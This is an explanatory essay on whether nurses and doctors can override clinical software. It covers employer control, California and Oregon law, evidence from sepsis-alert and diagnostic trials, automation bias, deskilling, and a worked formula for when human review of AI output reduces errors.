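An insurer that disagrees with a doctor can refuse to pay for a treatment, but an employer can also fire the doctor. Professional codes tend to assume that practitioners are free to refuse, as an engineer can refuse to seal a drawing. A hospital nurse who refuses an instruction risks losing wages, and someone else usually chose the software that produced the instruction.

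Most American doctors now have an employer too. According to the Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions*, 82.0% of US physicians worked for hospitals or corporate entities on 1 January 2026, with 59.7% employed by hospitals and 22.3% by companies such as insurers and private equity firms. The total may be too high, because the study could have counted some physician-owned corporations as corporate employers, as Becker's ASC notes in *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent*. A survey in the AMA's *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* gives lower figures for 2024: 34.5% in hospital-owned practices, 12.2% working directly for a hospital and 6.5% in practices owned by private equity. The GAO estimates that at least 47% were employed by or affiliated with hospital systems that year, up from less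 than 30% in 2012.

### The ban on corporate medicine and how companies avoid it

Most states have some form of the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, according to National Law Review. It bars laypeople and their companies from controlling clinical decisions. In its strict form it also stops them from owning medical practices or employing physicians, much as Rule 5.4 keeps non-lawyers from owning law firms. Oregon's supreme court adopted a strict version in 1947. *Behind Oregon's first-in-nation law curbing corporate medicine* (Henry, 2026) describes a state lawmaker who was puzzled that companies were buying up Oregon's clinics nearly 80 years later despite the doctrine.

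Many states exempt hospitals from their bans on companies employing physicians. Other companies use what the law firm Hooper Lundy calls the "friendly physician" model. A physician owns the practice on paper and hires a management company to run the business side, often including the technology. Another agreement may set when the physician must give up the shares, so the company can replace an owner who won't cooperate. The company can choose the software that every doctor in the practice uses without employing any of them.

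Oregon tightened its doctrine on the corporate practice of medicine in 2025. *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) lists what now counts as illegal "de facto control" by a management company, including having the final say over clinical staffing levels, clinical standards and how long a physician may see a patient. A company can exercise this control through software, so the law could in principle apply to a scheduling program as well as to a manager.

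But these limits don't apply to hospitals, which employ nearly three-quarters of the employed physicians in the national count. The law also doesn't cover registered nurses. Management companies with older contracts have until 2029 to comply.

Private parties can sue under the Oregon law. In April 2026, a group of emergency physicians in Eugene asked a federal court to stop a hospital system from replacing them with a practice they allege is controlled by an out-of-state management company. After hearing testimony, the judge doubted that the arrangement, which had no written contracts, complied with the law. A ruling on how much control over staffing the law allows would also matter for software, although the dispute isn't about AI.

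### How software overrides a clinician without giving an order

An employer can discourage professionals from overriding an algorithm without forbidding it. A hospital can fill in the recommended drug and dose on its order form in advance, so that accepting them takes one click and changing them takes several. It can also require clinicians to type a reason for each change, and send a record of the change to a manager.

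A hospital's protocol can turn a software alert into an order. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, received an elderly patient with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and refused, because fluid that her kidneys couldn't remove might end up in her lungs. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The patient may well have had sepsis. If Hart was also right about the fluids, the fault lay in a protocol that required treatment based on an alert, before anyone had examined the patient.

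Staffing software limits judgment less visibly. If it gives a nurse six patients instead of four, the time for each falls from 15 minutes an hour to 10, and the nurse has less chance to notice what a monitor missed. *I'm a neurology ICU nurse* (Kennedy and Cockerell) describes a patient score that ran from one to infinity and that nobody understood. Nurses could no longer use it to argue that a very sick patient needed one nurse's full attention. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for someone who could override the scheduling system. The nurse is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so the story illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common it is.

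### Fifteen minutes a call

Kaiser Permanente, California's largest private employer, has nurses who advise patients by phone. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses say that managers routinely criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time affects a monthly performance score. Another nurse told KFF Health News of an unwritten 12-minute limit. Pa Vue, who represents colleagues in performance meetings, has seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software's recommendation on professional grounds.

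A limit on average call time puts the most pressure on nurses during the calls that need the most judgment. If 99 of a nurse's 100 calls in a week average 14.5 minutes, one 75-minute call raises the average to 15.1, over the limit. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until police arrived. Another nurse said she had held back from comforting a woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis, because she feared a reprimand.

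Kaiser denies using average call time to assess staff and says people oversee its tools. Sanchez hasn't seen anyone lose a job over long calls, and a 2024 records request to a state regulator found no patient complaints about call times. But patients may not realise that a nurse has cut advice short, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that care didn't suffer. The nurses' accounts are much better evidence of how managers behaved than of harm to patients, since a nurse rarely learns what happened after the call.

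### Who was right when they disagreed

The Markup reports that in a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, two-thirds of more than 2,000 nurses said their assessment had at some point differed from a computer's prediction. The union campaigns against many of these tools, and nurses who distrust them had more reason to answer. Even a representative survey of nurses couldn't show how often their assessments were right.

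Studies that compare alerts with patients' outcomes can give better evidence, and their results are mixed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large vendor of medical records software, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a nurse who doubted an alert would usually have been right. Epic says other studies found that the model improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better.

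Scientific American also describes a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried out on cancer patients. Nurses found its alerts too vague to act on, and the hospital dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

Kaiser has stronger evidence for a system that predicts which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020), many of them Kaiser researchers, compared patients whose scores reached the alert threshold before hospitals switched the alerts on with patients whose scores reached it afterward. After adjusting for other differences, they found that patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days once staff received the alerts. Kaiser has since estimated that the system saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media.

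Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms, which bedside staff had to check anyway. If Mitchell meant this system, one false alarm for each real one seems acceptable in exchange for fewer deaths. On a short-staffed ward, though, each check takes a nurse away from other patients.

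A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether employees can tell when software is wrong. In 2016 the county's child-abuse hotline began using a program that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk to the child. The social workers who screen reports decide whether to open an investigation, but for the highest scores the default is to open one, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline. The fault made the program display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They probably noticed because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

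Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that the screeners reduced the racial gap in how often reports led to investigations. The gap between Black and white children was 9 percentage points, compared with the 20 it would have been if the program had decided alone. Both studies concern a statistical score much simpler than current AI, which can also give fluent reasons for a mistaken recommendation.

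### What protects a clinician who disagrees

| Protection | Who can enforce it | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Union contract clauses on new technology | The union, usually through grievances and arbitration | Nurses have used them to demand talks and challenge tools |
| Oregon's 2025 limits on management companies | The attorney general, or private parties in court | One major suit, not about AI |
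| California's AB 1979, on clinicians' independent judgment | Licensing boards and the regulators of hospitals and clinics | None yet, since it takes effect in 2027 |
| California's older ban on punishing complaints about unsafe care | The state, or the worker in court | Doctors and nurses have sued under it |

Unions have won the most so far. The California Nurses Association's contract with Kaiser requires notice of new technology, though the union says Kaiser doesn't always give it. The union stopped a pilot that would have used cameras to replace the nurses who sit with confused patients. It also opposed an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser stopped testing the tool in November 2024 but told union representatives that it might return. At UC Davis, the nurses' contract entitled them to a formal discussion before the chest sensors arrived, but the hospital still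 ran its pilot.

A separate agreement between Kaiser and a group of unions representing about 62,000 of its workers set up a national AI task force in 2025, with five members from each side. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, call the agreement a landmark, though Kochan helped prepare both sides for the talks and so isn't fully detached. The unions wanted to be involved from the moment managers defined a problem, while management worried about confidentiality and the number of departments that buy their own technology. The task force can make recommendations, but the summary of its powers includes no veto.

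Other contracts are newer or weaker. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won limits on AI in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). In New York, the Montefiore hospital system moved to cut 12 nursing positions in an AI restructuring a few months after a nurses' strike produced a new contract. World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) accuses the union of a sellout, so it isn't a neutral source on the contract, but the planned cuts suggest that the nurses had little protection against losing work to AI. Most American doctors and nurses have no union contract.

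California came close to giving clinicians a protected right to override software. On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, both sponsored by the nurses' association. AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to let licensed professionals exercise independent judgment when software informs care. It also bars AI from independently doing work legally reserved for licence holders. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes a July version of the bill that would also have stopped employers from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work.

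Hospitals had opposed an earlier draft. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, argued on behalf of the California Hospital Association that a hospital cannot "ensure" independent judgment, because only the individual clinician can exercise it. That is true, but the hospital sets the workloads, alerts and targets that leave a clinician more or less room for judgment. The association became neutral after amendments, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

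Kaiser's online visits for mental health patients could become an early test of AB 1979. In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), a union alleges that the tool screens patients without a clinician reviewing the result in real time. KQED reports that Kaiser clinicians told a hearing in San Francisco that unlicensed phone operators and algorithms were directing patients to inadequate care. The outcome would depend largely on whether regulators consider this sorting a clinical task that requires a licence.

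According to a California Legislature analysis, the vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from punishing a health worker solely for overriding the software or for relying on it, and would have let the worker complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. It would also have stopped hospitals and developers from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the software, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

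Newsom objected that the bill would require the commissioner to judge clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). The objection is fair, because a hospital may dismiss a nurse for a careless override, and someone then has to decide whether it was careless. Legislators could address this by having a licensing board advise the commissioner. The veto message didn't discuss the liability provision. Without the bill, clinicians risk discipline if they override the software and may be blamed if they follow it and it was wrong.

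The unions also wanted to protect jobs. In a National Nurses United press release, the president of California's labour federation said AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had backed and vetoed two that would have protected health workers. One of the new laws stops employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, according to a release from the governor's office, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). A manager might satisfy that rule by glancing at a nurse's score before signing a warning, much as an insurer's medical director can satisfy a rule on denials.

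People who report harm have older protections. California forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who complain about unsafe care, and it presumes retaliation if the facility punishes them within 120 days of the complaint. Mark Fahlen, a physician who lost his hospital privileges after complaining about nurses' work, sued under this law. In 2014 the state's supreme court let the suit go ahead even though he hadn't first had the hospital's decision overturned in court. Overriding an alert isn't a complaint, though, so a nurse who does it quietly may also have to file a report to gain this protection. Oregon's 2025 law helps those who speak publicly by voiding most agreements that stop physicians and nurse practitioners from criticising a current employer, including a hospital.

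### The employers' case against variation

Employers can reply that patients also suffer when professionals differ for no good reason. In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (1973), Wennberg and Gittelsohn found that surgeons removed tonsils at a rate of 151 per 10,000 people in one part of Vermont and 13 in another. Differences in illness could hardly explain a gap that large, so some patients were probably having needless surgery or missing surgery they needed.

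Standard procedures can also save lives. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports that infections fell by up to two-thirds in Michigan intensive care units that adopted five steps for inserting and managing catheters. A hospital can't find the doctor who skips such steps if it keeps no record of departures from the procedure.

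But the Michigan programme used steps supported by good evidence and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped one. A 15-minute limit on calls has no comparable evidence and takes discretion away from the nurse. Hart's refusal to give fluids also had an explanation that anyone at the bedside could check.

Employers could use their records to tell good overrides from careless ones. Suppose nurses override 200 sepsis alerts and follow another 200, and the hospital later finds sepsis in 10 of the overridden cases and 60 of the followed ones. The nurses are mostly dismissing the right alerts, and a clinician can review the 10 cases they missed. But if the hospital also counts overrides against nurses in a monthly score, they have a reason to follow alerts they doubt, which makes the comparison much less useful.

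## Does a required human review preserve human judgment?

Most professional rules on AI are based on the belief that a qualified person's review improves the decision. The AMA wants a physician able to step in, California wants lawyers to verify what AI produces, and insurers' denials often need a medical director's signature. A hospital can test whether its nurses improve on the software by comparing their overrides with patients' later diagnoses.

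A review can catch errors, settle who is responsible for the result, and keep professionals able to make the decision without the machine. A review that does one of these may not do the others. A doctor who signs every AI output without reading it takes on responsibility but catches no errors. A lawyer who has checked AI drafts for ten years may still catch plenty of errors but no longer be able to write a good draft alone.

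### When a second look reduces errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct ones. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed, plus the ones the reviewer added:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong decisions but changes a share *f* of the right ones to wrong. Then *ed* has to exceed (1 − *e*)*f*, which means *e* has to exceed *f*/(*d* + *f*).

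For example, a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct outputs has a threshold of 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. The table shows this reviewer's effect on 1,000 outputs from a weaker and a better system.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 27 | 29 |
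| Errors after review | 77 (7.7%) | 39 (3.9%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but improves the weaker system and nearly doubles the error rate of the better one. An overturn rate of 3% is not unusually high. In Utah's prescription pilot, the first physicians questioned about 6% of the recommended renewals, which a second physician then accepted.

The calculation assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same as the AI improves, which they probably would not. Obvious errors tend to disappear first, so the remaining ones are harder to catch. A reviewer who hardly ever finds an error may also stop looking, which would lower both rates. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error knows the right answer, and it leaves out the reviewer's time.

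Its least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally serious. Renewing a drug that has become dangerous can kill a patient, whereas wrongly holding up a renewal of hay-fever tablets leads only to a phone call. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output, the threshold becomes f/(10d + f), or about 0.6%, and review is worth having even for the system that errs 2% of the time. In cancer screening, wrongly overturning an output can be the more serious error, since a patient may die if a radiologist dismisses a tumour that the software found. A rule requiring review of everything is therefore unlikely to suit both tasks.

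### Doctors with AI against AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, run in late 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients, and half of them could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

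These physicians had to work out for themselves what to ask GPT-4, so they were not reviewing its answers in the way most professional rules describe. When the model worked alone, the researchers gave it a prompt they had refined. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case beforehand, which is much of the work in a real clinic. Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

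Later trials gave physicians better tools. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised AI assessed each case independently, and the software then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than they did with conventional resources, and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. Good design can apparently close the gap that appeared in 2023, but both groups only did about as well as the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made spoken suggestions during the consultation. It also suggests that the value of such tools may depend on how they fit into a physician's reasoning as well as on the model's ability.

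MedPage Today (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians who used it on rheumatology cases worked faster but were no more accurate than those who didn't.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the formula. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

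The physicians would have done better by copying the AI every time, since the reported counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. When the AI was wrong, they ended up with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, so *d* was about 34%. When it was right, they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases, so *f* was about 10%. At those rates, giving physicians the final say reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and this one was wrong 12.5% of the time.

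These were exam questions, and the physicians had already committed to an answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that newer systems have long surpassed. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so unless the physicians also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, giving them the final say would do more harm.

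Doctors improved on AI in one study of a different kind of task, writing explanations of end-of-life decisions in intensive care for patients' relatives. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals gave high ratings for medical validity to an estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 65% of the explanations that physicians wrote alone and 53% of the unrevised AI drafts. The study covered a single hospital and measured ratings, not what happened to families. These explanations have no single right answer that a reviewer could replace with a wrong one, so revision may carry less risk there than in diagnosis.

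### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

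Training in AI doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases without planted errors, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with them, so the bad advice lowered their accuracy even though they usually resisted it.

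Half of the advice in that group was wrong, far more than a physician should see in practice. So the trial shows how physicians respond to an error, but not how often they would see one. A reviewer who sees one error in 1,000 outputs is probably less alert than one who sees three errors in just over an hour.

Showing the AI's sources can make its errors more convincing. In 48 of the dermatologists' cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. The AMA's policy of promoting tools that disclose their data sources could therefore make physicians more likely to accept some errors. Apparent support also made physicians much more likely to accept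 correct advice (77% of the time, compared with 34%), so this isn't a reason to hide the sources.

People also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its help did not make them more accurate on average, because they discounted its advice. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) cites a finding that about 75% of studies on the subject detected this aversion to algorithms, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts.

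A reviewer can have both faults, as the dermatologists did, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical is a poor remedy. They need to get better at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a warning makes the reviewer in the table catch 60% of errors instead of 50%, but also overturn 5% of correct outputs instead of 3%. The threshold rises from 5.7% to 7.7%, so the more suspicious reviewer is useful for fewer systems.

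### The argument for taking the doctor out

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House health adviser, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in *JAMA* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They write that once AI is consistently better alone, humans who step in to correct it are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

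A 2024 review of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine, found that people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone only when the people alone had been better than the AI. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Most of this research tested older systems, but as AI improves, adding a person should less often improve on the AI's results.

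Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. By the formula, a reviewer who catches half of such a system's errors reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than one in 2,000 correct outputs. The dermatologists overturned about one in ten.

But the formula doesn't support the article's claim that humans make AI worse whenever AI is better than humans alone. A physician who would be wrong 15% of the time unaided can still improve the results of an AI that is wrong 7% of the time, if the physician catches half of its errors and rarely changes its correct answers. The two reviews of experiments suggest that people usually haven't managed this, though many of the experiments did little to help them decide when to intervene.

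Readers have a financial reason to be cautious about the article, because Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that provides primary care online. Southwick also reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the article's case "remains unproven" because the studies did not reflect real-world medicine. Emanuel accepts that few studies took place in clinics, and blames this on a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment.

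The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that physicians have to be in the loop. Owens reports that Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people wouldn't, but the article was about cognitive tasks, and treating chest pain may also require physical care. Whyte also didn't answer the main claim, since patients can prefer a doctor who makes their care slightly worse. The framework the AMA had just published gives a better answer, that physicians weigh competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. For example, a reviewer who knows that a patient dreads surgery has information the software may lack.

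In a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% of respondents said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The survey measures what doctors want, and they have a stake in the answer.

Robert Wachter, a physician who had predicted in a book that AI-aided doctors would provide the best care, conceded more than the AMA did. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agreed that AI given a well-chosen set of facts will often outperform doctors, who "may sometimes get in the way". But he questioned where those facts would come from, because patients usually don't know which details matter. He cited an Oxford study in which laypeople who described cases to an AI got much worse diagnoses than the AI gave from written summaries. Emanuel and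 Baker-Butler replied that those laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that a person with the worst headache of their life would say so. This is a fair criticism of the study, though real patients also play down symptoms or forget them.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence from practice is a study of 461 online urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. An AI questioned each patient by text and then recommended treatment. Judges rated its recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. The physicians had access to the AI's advice but may not have read it. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the complaints were simple, that the judges were not blinded, and that the AI had too little confidence to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The AI therefore beat the physicians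 on the cases where it was confident enough to make a recommendation, and left the others to them. This supports dividing the work between AI and physicians more than it supports removing the physicians.

### Who takes the blame

A review that adds errors might still be worth having if it makes someone responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish questioned what that responsibility amounts to. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and its maker.

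One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on them drew attention away from a design in which automation flew the aircraft nearly all the time and then returned control to the crew at a very difficult moment.

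Doctors can end up in a similar position. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and will look negligent if the AI is right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

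In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that promising oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a human seems certain to catch the flaws. Green proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the system went into use.

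His remedy suits a government better than a private clinic, which has no public to consult, but licensing boards and insurers could ask for the same evidence. It would also expose reviews that involve almost no judgment, though some of these can be doubted without an experiment, such as a denial that a Cigna doctor signed in 1.2 seconds.

A person can also be responsible for a system without checking each of its outputs. A physician could be accountable for choosing the system, testing it on the clinic's own patients, watching its results and switching it off when they worsen. This physician would have far more power to prevent harm than one who gets a few seconds with each case, so it would be fairer to discipline them when things go wrong. But nobody would consider each patient individually, which a patient with an unusual illness may need.

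### Skills that people stop using

The most cited evidence that AI erodes medical skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, and the study compared those from the three months after the change with colonoscopies from the three months before it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it.

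A fall of six points could lead to more deaths if it lasted, but the study can't show that lost skill caused it. The study didn't randomise the doctors' exposure to AI, and the periods before and after may have differed in other ways. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even the examinations that used AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of procedures to build.

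Most people get worse at things they stop doing, so the worry doesn't depend on this one study. How much the loss of skill matters depends on what happens when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Emanuel himself says hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

Requiring human review does little to prevent the loss of skill. Reading and agreeing with a finished diagnosis is much easier than reaching one from a patient's confused account, and it exercises less diagnostic skill. As reviewers lose that skill, they will probably catch fewer errors. A profession could then require human review for decades while it became steadily less useful.

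### Making review more than a signature

Reviewers do the most good where errors are common, so the simplest improvement is to send them only the cases the AI is unsure about. Suppose the AI that makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs marks 200 outputs as uncertain, including 15 of the errors. If the reviewer from the table checked only those 200, they would correct seven or eight errors and add five or six. About 18 errors would remain, compared with 20 without any review and 39 if the same person reviewed everything. Rajpurkar proposes a version of this for radiology, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. The Swedish mammography trial also used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each image. The approach fails if the AI is confident but wrong, so someone still has to check a random sample of the cases it clears.

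Software can also tell the reviewer where to look within a case. The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three AI models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Other AI models do much of the checking in this design, so if all the models share a blind spot, a green light could make the physician trust a wrong answer even more.

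A second person can check every output the first reviewer wants to overturn. Suppose this cuts wrongful overturns from 3% to 1%, but also causes the pair to drop some good corrections, so they catch 40% of errors instead of 50%. For the system that is wrong 2% of the time, errors after review fall from 39 per 1,000 to about 22. The second person reviews only disputed cases, so the extra work is modest.

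The order of work matters too, though the evidence is thin. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's might protect their skill, because they would keep making diagnoses themselves. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who did this scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first, but the difference could have been due to chance.

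Reviewers can catch more errors if they know something the AI doesn't, as the nurse in Nevada and the child-abuse screeners in Pennsylvania did. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has to find errors by reasoning alone, which becomes harder as the AI reasons better. Time with the patient may therefore improve a review more than another hour of training in AI.

To maintain their skills, doctors need regular work without AI, even if they review cases the rest of the time. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators for the same reason. A clinic could set aside one session a month for unassisted diagnosis and have the AI check the results afterwards. Patients in that session might get slightly worse care, which would be hard to justify if the AI were much better than the doctors. Simulated cases may therefore be fairer.

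None of these designs is much use unless someone measures whether it works. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could add wrong outputs to a reviewer's queue and withdraw them before they take effect. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points. It could estimate how often reviewers wrongly override the AI by asking independent experts to judge a sample of overrides. The conditions the AMA adopted in June 2026 require data showing that the tool is safe and effective, but no data on the physicians who direct it.

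## What professional bodies do when their members profit from automation

A professional can collect a fee for reviewing work whether or not the review improves it. If members earn more by overseeing a machine than by doing the work themselves, their professional body has a reason to welcome automation, as long as the rules still require a professional to oversee the machine. American anesthesiologists have worked under a similar arrangement for decades, overseeing nurses rather than machines.

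### One anesthesiologist, four operating rooms

Nurse anesthetists, nurses with advanced training, can give anesthesia for most operations. Medicare calculates the fee by adding base units for the procedure to one unit for every 15 minutes, then multiplying the total by a dollar amount. An anesthesiologist receives the whole fee for handling a case alone, but half the fee for each case when he or she "medically directs" two to four at once, according to the billing manual in CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017). Medicare pays the nurse the other half, according to AAPC's *Back to Basics*.

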